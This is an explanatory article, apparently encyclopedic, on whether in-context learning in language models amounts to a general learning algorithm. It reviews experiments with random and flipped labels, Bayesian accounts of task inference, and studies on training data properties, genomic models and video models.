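# In-context learning: does pretraining produce a general learning algorithm?

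## What is in-context learning, and when would it count as a learning algorithm?

In-context learning is a language model's improvement at a task due to material in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, if someone pastes in four film reviews labeled positive or negative, followed by an unlabeled fifth, the model will usually label the fifth correctly. Since 2020, researchers have disagreed about whether the model learns something from the four reviews or whether they only indicate which of its existing skills to use.

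A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the actual next tokens become more probable. The result is a base model. Developers usually train it further on instructions, preferences and rewards, which is called post-training.

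After training, the model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but the context changes. The context is everything the model can read when it makes a prediction, including its own earlier output. A demonstration is an example placed in the context that pairs an input with an output. Demonstrations don't change the weights, so the improvement they produce disappears when they are removed from the context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes in-context learning as suffering from long-term memory loss.

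### One prompt, four sets of labels

Suppose a prompt contains four short reviews with labels and a fifth without one. An experimenter can keep the reviews and change the labels.

| Text in the prompt | Correct | Random | Flipped | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| Two hours I will never get back | negative | negative | positive | bar |
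| The cast is superb | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| Dull from start to finish | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| I left the cinema delighted | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| *Answer from prior knowledge alone* | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
| *Answer from the pairings alone* | positive | a guess | negative | foo |

Correct labels cannot distinguish the two explanations, since the model would answer "positive" under either. Random labels destroy the rule that connects reviews to labels but preserve the kind of text, the set of possible labels and the layout. Any accuracy above chance then has to come from what these preserved features reveal and from the model's prior, meaning the weight it gives to each possible task before it sees any demonstrations. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that random labels reduced the accuracy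 of the models of the day very little.

The two explanations predict different answers when the labels in the demonstrations are flipped. Experimenters still score answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations gets a low score. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that scores 80% with correct labels and would score 20% if it reversed every answer. A score that stays above 50% means that the model relied more on its prior than on the demonstrations.

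The labels "foo" and "bar" don't hint at which class they represent. A model that recognises the fifth review as favourable still needs the example pairs to determine which word labels favourable reviews. Even arbitrary symbols can carry hints, though. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* that models tended to associate the digit 0 with "negative", so they randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for each prompt.

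### What GPT-3 showed, and what it left open

The name "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. At the time, the standard way to get good performance on a particular language task was fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues then tested it without changing its weights, using an instruction and no demonstrations ("zero-shot"), one demonstration, or as many as fit in its 2,048-token context, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot").

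Brown and colleagues described the process as two nested loops. In the outer loop, pretraining changes the weights over a vast number of texts, and the model acquires a broad set of skills and pattern-recognition abilities. In the inner loop, which they called "in-context learning", the model uses those abilities to adapt to a task within a single text. Some ordinary documents contain small repeated tasks, such as a run of sums or a list of corrected spellings, so the outer loop rewards a model that gets better as the run goes on. Brown and colleagues called the two loops together "meta-learning", the general term for training across many tasks so that the system learns a new one quickly.

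The most striking evidence came from puzzles that Brown and colleagues invented for the purpose. In one, the model had to recover a word from a string with a random character after each letter, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no demonstrations, 45% with one and 67% in the few-shot condition. For words with their letters cycled round ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably"), the figures were 4%, 22% and 38%. For words spelled backwards, it solved under 1% in every condition. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million weights up, and on the character-removal puzzle accuracy rose more steeply with the number of demonstrations in the larger models. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy without demonstrations rose steadily with model size, and accuracy with demonstrations rose faster.

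But accuracy that rises with more demonstrations does not show that the model learned a new task, as two results in the same paper illustrate. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 went from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 71.2% with many. A demonstration about one question rarely contains the answer to another, so most of that gain must reflect better use of facts already in the weights. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. Brown and colleagues credit the fill-in-the-blank layout of the demonstrations, from which the model could infer that the answer was exactly one word. One demonstration was not enough, and gave lower accuracy than none.

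Brown and colleagues chose terms that left open whether GPT-3 learns tasks "from scratch" or recognises tasks from training, and they listed this uncertainty among the limitations of their work. They thought the answer probably differed from task to task. In their view, GPT-3 must have learned translation in pretraining, but it seemed to learn to unscramble words on the spot, since it could rarely do so without demonstrations. They also thought such puzzles seldom occur in text, though they could not confirm this. Later work has not settled the question. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) describes a field confused by contradictory findings, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of statistical theory, still calls in-context learning poorly understood.

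If demonstrations only help a model locate skills it already has, it can do little beyond what its training text covers. Min and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may then fail on any task where the model has not already captured the link between inputs and labels, and that progress on such tasks would need a different training objective or supervised training on labelled data. If pretraining instead produces a reusable procedure for working out new mappings, then human text served partly as practice material, and the model could apply the procedure to data that no person has ever written about. Predicting text would then be a way to produce something more general than a store of human knowledge.

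### A map from datasets to predictors

A learning algorithm here means a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a predictor. Given a dataset D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)} and a new input x′, a language model with fixed weights θ computes some function f_θ(D, x′). When D is held constant, this is a function of x′ alone, and therefore a predictor. Changing D gives a different predictor with the same weights.

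Many functions of this form ignore D, so the definition needs another condition. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) counts a function as a learning algorithm only if its predictions improve as D grows, and as "general-purpose" only if they improve across a wide range of tasks. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) makes the condition exact for a given class of functions, such as all linear functions. A model learns the class in context, up to an error η, if for every ε between 0 and 1 there is a number M such that its average error is at most η + ε on prompts with M or more demonstrations. The η allows for a model too simple to get every function in the class exactly right.

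These definitions don't require weights to change. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line to points, is an in-context learner of linear functions. A trained model differs in that it gets its procedure from an optimisation process rather than from a statistician.

Not everyone would call in-context learning "learning". In an interview for The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, Sewon Min argued that if learning means gaining an intrinsic ability that was not there before, it has to involve weight updates, and that whatever happens at test time is a consequence of learning in pretraining. That definition is coherent, but a fixed procedure can still produce new results. The least-squares formula never changes, for example, yet it can fit lines that nobody has fitted before. The definition therefore leaves part of the question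 open. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, and that a full account of it requires experiments.

### Recognition and learning on one scale

Pan and colleagues gave the two explanations the names that most later work uses. Task recognition means using demonstrations to identify a task that the model could already perform. Task learning means using them to acquire an input-output mapping that the model did not already have. They also wrote recognition as an equation:

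p(y | x′, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = p(y | x′, {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ})

In words, the model's prediction depends on which inputs appear and which labels appear, but not on which label sits beside which input.

This works for the film-review case but not for some others. Suppose a system has stored only two operations on numbers, doubling and squaring. The demonstration 2 → 4 fits both, and a second demonstration, 3 → 9, fits only squaring. The pairing mattered and the second demonstration helped, yet the system only chose between two things it could already do. It could not have fit a demonstration such as 3 → 10. Least squares, given two points, finds the line through them even if no one has ever computed that slope, though it can't find the right mapping when the data come from a curve. Both procedures choose from a set of candidate mappings, but the set for least squares is infinite, and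 it calculates the right member instead of looking it up.

On this view, recognition and learning are plausibly two ends of one scale. Between them, a system might combine stored parts into something new, such as "double, then add one". *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) treats this as a separate category, between selecting a familiar task and inferring an unfamiliar rule. In its example, a robot already knows a rule about colour and a rule about order, and has to infer from a demonstration that both apply. Pan and colleagues concede that, in their own experiments, a model that handles arbitrary labels may be mapping the pattern back onto concepts from pretraining, which one could call an advanced form of recognition.

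The balance can also shift within a single task. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a test with an invented operator that adds two numbers and then adds one, so that 51 and 36 give 88. With no demonstrations, the model output a request for the rule. As the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight, its answers shifted from ordinary addition to the new rule.

### Four tests

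Four tests of a model's behaviour help place it on this scale, though a model near the recognition end can pass some of them.

*Does the output depend on how inputs are paired with labels?* If an experimenter shuffles the labels and the output stays the same, the model did not get its mapping from the demonstrations, though it may have used them in other ways. If the output changes, the model may be learning the mapping, or it may be choosing between tasks it already knows, as in the doubling and squaring example.

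*Does accuracy grow with more data?* If a model is only recognizing the task, its accuracy should level off once the task is clear, often after a handful of demonstrations, whereas a model learning a complicated rule can benefit from many more. The shape of the accuracy curve therefore matters more than whether accuracy improves at all. Kirsch and colleagues combine this question with the one about new tasks. They call it task identification when a system improves with more data, but only on tasks very similar to those in its training.

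Researchers usually test whether evidence in the prompt can override a model's prior beliefs by flipping the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews are labeled "negative" and vice versa. Success is informative, although the model could have picked up the skill of giving opposite answers from text. Failure is less informative than it seems, because a sensible learner with long experience of the word "positive" should need more than a few strange labels to override that experience.

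*Does it work on tasks absent from training?* Success on an out-of-distribution task, a kind of task that the training data did not contain, would be the most direct evidence of learning. It is also the hardest evidence to obtain, because pretraining datasets are so large. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 three-digit addition problems from their test and found only 17. GPT-3 therefore probably had not memorised the answers, but addition is common on the internet, so the task itself was not new to it. The Gradient even claims that essentially nothing is out of distribution for a large enough model. Researchers can instead build artificial tasks. *Illusion or Algorithm?* does this, with separate tests of whether a model can match patterns for which it has no stored associations and whether it can override associations it does have. Researchers can also train a small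 model from scratch on data they control completely. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) did this with linear functions, though that setup is much simpler than a language model.

### A wider definition

Labeled demonstrations are only one way for context to help. Min and colleagues distinguished a strict sense of learning, capturing the link between inputs and labels, from a looser one that includes adapting to the format and the kind of text. Their models did learn in the looser sense. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) defines in-context learning much more broadly, to include any sequence task in which earlier material non-trivially lowers the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) on later predictions. The definition compares the best predictor that sees the whole context with the best one that sees only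 the current item and its position.

Under a broad definition, in-context learning includes following an instruction, continuing a time series, playing a role, and working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Lampinen and colleagues suggest that learning from demonstrations may develop from these simpler uses of context, since language is full of parallel constructions in which continuing a pattern helps predict what comes next. *Nested Learning* (2025) adopts a similarly general definition, partly because much of the theory had restricted the term to transformers and a single training objective.

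Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that such a broad definition may make the term seem vacuous. They argue that most people would agree a model has learned something if it meets a truly novel definition in its context and then uses it to answer questions correctly. They see only a small step from there to tracking new entities through a paragraph. The broad definition does suit cases where a model learns without labelled pairs, from instructions or from its own attempts at a game. However, it sets a very low bar for a learning algorithm. According to Lampinen and colleagues, even an n-gram model, which predicts each word from only the last few words, shows some basic adaptation to context, but it has no interesting ability to generalise.

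## Why would predicting text produce a learner?

GPT-3 learned to use demonstrations as a by-product of training to predict the next token. A short mathematical argument that predates GPT-3 explains why this might happen in any system that minimises prediction error on sequences from many sources.

### The best predictor for a mixture of tasks

Suppose that each training sequence comes about in two steps. Some process first draws a task t with probability p(t), and then generates a sequence of inputs and outputs that follows this task. The predictor sees the sequence but never sees t. A sequence s then turns up with overall probability

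p(s) = Σₜ p(t) p(s | t)

Pretraining measures error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. Over a whole sequence, these losses add up to −log q(s), where q(s) is the probability the model gives to the sequence. The expected loss is

−Σₛ p(s) log q(s) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy of the sequences, is unpredictability that no model can remove. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The model with the lowest expected loss is therefore the mixture p.

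A mixture sounds like a bland compromise between tasks, but a language model predicts one item at a time, given everything before it. Write D for the demonstrations so far and x for the new input, and assume that x alone gives no clue about the task. Conditioning the mixture on D and x then gives

p(y | x, D) = Σₜ p(t | D) p(y | x, t), with p(t | D) ∝ p(t) p(D | t)

This is the posterior predictive, an average of each task's predictions, weighted by how probable the task is given the prior and the demonstrations. A perfect predictor must match these probabilities, so it has to infer the task from the context. Its weights stay fixed, so whatever it infers must be stored in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes as it processes text.

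In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) made this argument for networks with a memory and illustrated it with coins of unknown bias. They trained a small network on runs of ten tosses, with a new coin for each run. After h heads in n tosses, the textbook solution predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). It needs only the two counts, so its possible states form a grid, and heads-then-tails leads to the same state as tails-then-heads. The trained network had learned a procedure for estimating a coin's bias, and its memory states formed a very similar grid.

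The mixture also learns quickly. Its total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the task from the start by at most log(1/p(t)), however long the sequence. For a task with prior p(t) = 0.1, this bound is 3.3 bits. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a later result of the same form, in which the error due to the context is at most log(N)/τ for a mixture of N components and a context of length τ.

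The argument holds even though web text isn't sorted into tasks, because anything hidden that shapes a whole document, such as its topic, language or author, can serve as t. Ortega and colleagues showed that even a single endless stream can have this effect on a learner with limited memory, because each time the learner returns to an earlier memory state, the stretch that follows works like a new sequence from a different source. They warned that developers cannot easily control what such a system learns to learn.

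The derivation describes the predictor with the lowest possible loss, and a real network may fall short of it. Ortega and colleagues called it a very strong assumption that training reaches this predictor, since capacity, architecture and the optimiser all affect what training finds. There is evidence that language models do fall short. A Bayesian's current prediction should equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more observation, which is called the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply priors for statistical models, cites other 2024 results in which language models violated this property. On this evidence, in-context learning in real models is at best approximately Bayesian.

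### A worked example with flipped labels

Suppose the film reviews could come from only two tasks, normal labelling and flipped labelling. Under either task, nine labels in ten follow the rule and the other is a mistake. A favourable review labelled "negative" is then nine times as likely under the flipped task as under the normal one (0.9 against 0.1), so each such demonstration multiplies the odds of the flipped task by nine.

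| Prior on the flipped task | After 1 flipped demonstration | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | 7.5% | 42% | 87% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a prior of 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9, reach 1 to 1 after one flipped demonstration and 9 to 1 after two. The model should then label a new favourable review "negative" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. With a prior of 0.001, it would still be more likely to answer "positive" after two demonstrations, and would switch to "negative" only after more. With a prior of zero, no number of demonstrations would have any effect, because nine times zero is zero.

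The two explanations of in-context learning are therefore both cases of Bayesian inference, with different priors. The formula gives task recognition when the prior covers a short list of tasks, and task learning when it covers a broad family, such as every possible coin or every linear function. Researchers can also choose the prior deliberately and pretrain a network on synthetic datasets drawn from it, as with prior-fitted networks.

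The argument gives good reason to expect that a text predictor will adapt to its context. How generally it adapts depends on the tasks in the text and on how the network behaves outside them. Log loss penalises errors only on sequences that occur in training, so two networks with equal loss can behave differently on all other sequences. In experiments on small models, the number of different training tasks strongly affects how the network behaves on those other sequences.

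### Documents with hidden concepts

Few documents look like a prompt full of demonstrations, which is a problem for the argument. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* whether a model trained on ordinary documents could still infer the task from such a prompt. Their example is a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". Short biographies usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that has learned to recognise biographies could use this order to answer "Polish", even though "Mahatma Gandhi" almost never follows "German" in a real biography.

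In one model of pretraining, each document is generated by a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unseen states and emits a token at each step. Each document has a hidden concept θ that sets the probabilities of the moves. A prompt consists of independent demonstrations that share one concept θ*, separated by a delimiter such as a line break.

Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of demonstrations grows, the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one. The proof needs several assumptions:

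- The language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly.
- The concept behind the prompt belongs to the family of concepts behind the documents.
- The delimiter does not point strongly to one concept over another, and each demonstration starts roughly as text would start after a delimiter.
- Under θ*, no move between hidden states and no token has zero probability.

The last ingredient is a condition on how distinct the concepts are. For every other concept θ,

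Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up the evidence against θ from each token in one demonstration. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural joins between demonstrations. If the inequality holds, each further demonstration multiplies the odds against θ, like the factor of nine above, until only θ* is left. Longer demonstrations help because they add tokens on the left without adding joins on the right. Every token in a demonstration counts, so the model can infer much about the concept from the inputs alone, even if the labels are poor.

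To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC, with five concepts, 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. They trained small transformers (the design behind nearly all language models) and LSTMs, an older recurrent design that reads a sequence one item at a time, then tested both on prompts with 0 to 64 demonstrations. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In one setting, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out pretraining text, 1.33, but scored 81% and 85% in context. The theory does not explain that gap, because it assumes the model matches the pretraining distribution perfectly. Changing the order of the demonstrations also moved accuracy by 10 to 40 points, and GPT-3 is sensitive to order too.

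Three further experiments test the argument more directly. When Xie and colleagues pretrained on a single concept, extra demonstrations made no difference, since there was nothing to infer. In-context learning failed when they pretrained on random transitions, which contain every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but no concepts. It also failed when they drew prompts from five new concepts absent from pretraining, which is the case in the bottom row of the table.

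The GINC results are convincing evidence for recognition, but five concepts are an extremely narrow prior, so failure on a sixth is weak evidence about models pretrained on the web. Xie and colleagues suggested how a model might handle a new concept. If it learns operations such as copying or reordering separately from the content they act on, it could combine a known operation with content it had never seen in that role.

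### Properties of the training data

Training on mixed tasks does not always produce a learner, because a network can often reduce its loss by memorising instead. Chan, Santoro and colleagues studied this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence held eight labelled images and then a ninth image to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could store the label in its weights. When the character also appeared earlier in the sequence, the model could instead copy the label from there. Both methods give the right answer on those sequences, so log loss favours neither.

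The test separated them. Chan and colleagues used characters that the model had never seen and assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so that only the context could help. Several properties of the training data pushed the model towards using the context:

- **Burstiness.** In a bursty sequence, the character to be labelled had already appeared three times. Words behave like this too: a rare name that occurs once in a document will probably occur again. More bursty sequences gave better in-context learning.
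- **Many rare classes.** Accuracy in context improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which Chan and colleagues reached by rotating and mirroring the images. The more characters there are, the less often each one appears, and the harder its label is to memorise.
- **Unstable meanings.** It also helped to give each character several possible labels, with one label per sequence, or to vary the drawings more.

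All of these changes weakened memorisation, and some models that used the context early in training later drifted towards memorising. Language models both memorise and learn from context. Chan and colleagues trained a model that did both by making a few characters very common and most rare, with the frequency of the r-th most common character proportional to 1/r^α. At α = 1, the model memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from context. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same curve.

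Chan and colleagues took their model's success on unseen characters as evidence that models do more than draw on training examples. The result goes further than GINC, but every sequence poses the same kind of problem: find the similar image and return its label. The model learned a matching routine that works for new images, which is less general than being able to learn new kinds of rule. Results for LSTMs also differed between the two studies. They never rose above chance on the characters but beat the transformers on GINC. Xie and colleagues thought LSTMs might just be well suited to data from hidden Markov models.

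Neither dataset resembles prose. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of the ability in real web text. They proposed that it comes from pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template. In a medical report, for instance, "mortality rates again in 2015" comes shortly before "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs automatically, they updated a small trained model's weights by one step on the earlier phrase and checked whether the later phrase became easier to predict. If it did, the two phrases behaved like two examples of one task.

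They then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one, continued pretraining four GPT-2 models on the damaged text, and tested them on nine simple tasks, such as turning "fly" into "flew".

| What Chen and colleagues damaged | Relative drop in accuracy above chance |
|---|---|
| Random tokens, in the same quantity | 1.5% |
| Parallel structures | 51.1% |
| Parallel structures other than literal repetitions | 37.9% |
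| Other long-range dependencies | 17.5% |

The models had lost the ability to work out the task from the context, but they had not become worse at the tasks themselves. After fine-tuning on 128 examples, those trained on text without parallel structures did as well as those trained on randomly damaged text (62.4% against 62.1% for the largest model). Accuracy on the copying task fell by 82% even when literal repetitions were left in the training text, so practice on one kind of parallel seems to carry over to another. The phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, which may help explain why models can use demonstrations from far back in a prompt.

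The size of the effect is uncertain. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to pretrain from scratch, so they began with models that already had the ability. They also put random tokens where a pattern should continue, which teaches a model that patterns break and is harsher than leaving the patterns out. The largest model had only 1.6 billion weights. Still, the comparison with random damage is hard to explain unless parallel structure matters a great deal.

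### DNA and video

If in-context learning comes from repeated structure in the training data, it need not require text. DNA is full of repeats and recurring motifs. Evo2 is a family of models pretrained to predict the next nucleotide in genomes. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested these models on 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit. They wrote 0 and 1 as two randomly chosen nucleotides. For comparison, they gave the same problems, written in random digits, to the base models of Qwen3, a family of language models.

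Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations in both model families. At 128 demonstrations, the Evo2 models with 7 and 40 billion weights got more than 40% of answers exactly right, and the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model got nearly 35%. Guessing the most common output in the prompt did not become more accurate with more demonstrations.

A model could achieve some of this success by copying the output of a similar input. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so 128 demonstrations show half of them, and copying will often work for a rule that depends on one or two bits. But it cannot work for a rule that flips every bit, because each input has a different output and the test input is never among the demonstrations, so the right answer never appears there. The 40-billion-weight Evo2 model, which had trained on genomes, still got this rule right in five of eight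 trials (62.5%), though so few trials give only a rough estimate.

Breslow and colleagues call their result an existence proof and do not claim that Evo2 is the better learner. The largest Qwen3 model scored zero on the bit-flipping rule and 12.5% on repeating the input, yet Qwen3 repeats an input easily when the prompt uses familiar arrows and line breaks. Evo2, by contrast, was trained on long strings of a few symbols. Both models did worse as rules depended on more bits, with accuracy near 20% when a rule depended on all eight. In-context learning evidently does not require human language, but this does not show that the resulting learner is general, because its strengths still seem to follow its training data.

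The evidence from video models is more mixed. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial systems, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, in October and November 2026. One task was to scramble an image's colours using an invented rule that inverts one colour channel, shifts another and swaps them. The prompt always stated the rule in words. Without demonstrations, Gemini Omni did no better than leaving the image unchanged would have. One demonstration reduced the error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts for still images, and four demonstrations reduced it further in 28.

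A demonstration with only the scrambled image helped almost as much as one that also included the original. The scrambled image alone does not show which input colour becomes which output colour, so much of the gain must come from recognising the kind of result wanted. The same holds for several standard vision tasks, where the first demonstration brought most of the improvement by settling a convention, such as which colour stands for which direction of a surface. Gemini Omni improved more gradually on a grid world with invented rules, as expected if it were refining a rule. Gains were slight on a set of 50 visual reasoning tasks, and extra demonstrations made the results worse on some other tasks, apparently because the models blended elements from several of them.

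These systems are weaker evidence than Evo2 about where the ability comes from, because both accept text and reference images as well as video, and their training data are not public. Hochlehnert and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on video alone would learn in context, and whether repeated patterns in the training videos produce the ability, as they seem to in text.

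## Why do demonstrations with wrong labels still help?

The best-known evidence for the recognition view comes from demonstrations with random labels. Min and colleagues tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) to GPT-3, on 16 classification datasets, such as hate speech detection, and 10 multiple-choice datasets, such as science questions. They compared prompts with no demonstrations, prompts with correctly labeled demonstrations (16 by default), and prompts with demonstrations whose labels were drawn at random from the task's possible labels.

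They got answers from each model in two ways. The direct method picks the label to which the model gives the highest probability after the input, P(y | x). The channel method instead puts each possible label first and picks the one that makes the input most probable, P(x | y). Using both methods with six models gave 12 systems to compare.

Correct demonstrations usually helped a great deal, and demonstrations with random labels helped almost as much. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all systems, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Classification scores are F1, which combines the share of a class's members that a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class.

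However, when there are two possible labels, about half of random labels are correct by chance. Min and colleagues therefore also varied the share of correct labels, down to zero, on nine of the datasets. With every label wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification. Even then it did better than with no demonstrations. These figures are averages, and the effect varied between datasets. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels were enough to lower GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

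Two features of the experiment make the small average drops in accuracy less surprising. Three of the direct systems were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much there. In multiple choice, the correct answer to one question gives little help with another, so replacing it with a wrong answer removes little useful information. For example, knowing that water creates a valley, rather than feet, rock or sand, does not help a system identify the biome with the most vegetation.

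### What the demonstrations still supply

If the pairings contribute so little, the benefit must come from something else in the prompt. Min and colleagues started from demonstrations with random labels and removed other features.

| Change to the demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|
| Random news sentences replace the inputs | A loss of 3 to 16 points in three of the four systems tested |
| Random English words replace the labels | A loss of 5 to 16 points with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
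| Inputs appear without labels, or labels without inputs | Close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

The channel method probably tolerates strange labels because the model only has to read them, whereas in the direct method it has to produce the right one. The random words also weren't paired consistently with the inputs, so this test differs from one where arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" still follow a rule that the model could learn from the inputs.

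The layout of alternating inputs and labels mattered even when random words replaced the labels. With the channel method, real inputs paired with random words kept 75% to 87% of the benefit of correct demonstrations, while leaving the words out was significantly worse. Min and colleagues suggest that seeing input-label pairs prompts the model to complete the next pair in the same way.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab connects these results to the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, arguing that random labels remove only one of several sources of evidence about the task. For example, a list of film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", strongly suggests that the task is sentiment classification even when the labels are wrong. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) fits this account. It proves that a model pretrained on a mixture of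 hidden tasks can pick out the right one from a modest number of demonstrations, and describes this as identifying a task more than learning it. But the proof assumes that the pretraining mixture already contains the tasks, so it can't show that real models are limited to tasks from pretraining.

### Why training for in-context learning reduced the effect of labels

MetaICL was the least sensitive model, losing only 0.1 to 0.9 points with random labels. This seems odd, because it was the only one of the six explicitly trained to learn from demonstrations. In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) created the model by further training GPT-2 Large on a large collection of language tasks. At each step, they put several examples of one task into the context and trained the model to predict the label of another example. They then tested it on unseen tasks.

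Min and colleagues suggest that this training encouraged the model to use the easiest clues in the prompt, such as the layout and the set of labels, and that the pairing of inputs with labels is harder to use. This is plausible because MetaICL's training used each dataset's own label words, such as "hate" and "non-hate". A model that has learned what these words mean can often label the last example without using the earlier pairings, so learning to use them would reduce the training loss very little. By contrast, Chan and colleagues found in their image experiments that changing characters' labels between sequences made models rely more on context. MetaICL's insensitivity to wrong labels therefore probably reflects the tasks used in its extra training, and is poor evidence about what ordinary pretraining produces.

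### How much labels matter depends on the test

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averages over datasets had hidden large effects. They proposed two measures. Label-correctness sensitivity is the slope β₁ of a straight line fitted to accuracy y against the percentage s of correct labels:

y = β₀ + β₁s

The second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER), compares the damage done by random labels with the whole benefit of correct demonstrations:

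GLER = (y_correct − y_random) / (y_correct − y_none)

They limit the measure to between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means random labels work as well as correct ones, and a value of 1 means random labels eliminate the entire benefit.

The average sensitivity across 17 classification datasets was 0.309, using the direct method and accuracy as the score. At that slope, switching from all correct labels to all wrong ones lowers accuracy by about 31 points. Individual results varied widely. The table lists accuracies for GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX, and its last column applies the formula to them.

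| Task and model | No demonstrations | All wrong | Random | All correct | GLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-NeoX | 74.5% | 70.7% | 84.9% | 88.3% | 0.24 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | 75.5% | 49.4% | 53.6% | 90.3% | 1 |
| Types of question, GPT-NeoX | 21.2% | 34.8% | 42.6% | 67.4% | 0.54 |
| Financial news, GPT-NeoX | 21.9% | 25.0% | 33.6% | 80.2% | 0.80 |
| Matching medical questions, GPT-NeoX | 49.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 0.34 |

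On film reviews, the GPT-NeoX results suggest that correct labels hardly matter, while the GPT-J results suggest that they are essential. The GPT-NeoX figures for this task are rough, because results varied a lot between random choices of demonstrations. On the question-type task, demonstrations with only wrong labels raised accuracy by almost 14 points, presumably by revealing the categories and the layout, and correct labels added another 33. On the medical questions, GPT-NeoX's accuracy was close to chance whatever the labels were. Yoo and colleagues found that models were generally less sensitive to labels on tasks they could hardly do.

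The largest drop Yoo and colleagues report seems to come mostly from a change in how often each label appears. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 80.5% with correct labels to 14.0% with wrong ones. But it scored 87.7% when they shuffled the correct labels among the inputs, which breaks the pairings and keeps the number of each label. Most texts in this dataset have the same label, so making every label wrong also makes the rare labels common. A similar effect explains part of the gap between correct and random labels in the original study. When Min and colleagues drew random labels in realistic proportions, GPT-J's average drop with the channel method shrank from 5.0 to 3.5 points. Correct labels still mattered after Yoo and colleagues balanced the demonstrations on datasets like this one, with average sensitivities of 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J.

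Sensitivity rose as the number of demonstrations went from 1 to 16. It fell when the prompt described the task in more detail or when the experimenters used the channel method. In a comparison of five models, it generally grew with model size up to 6 billion weights and then levelled off.

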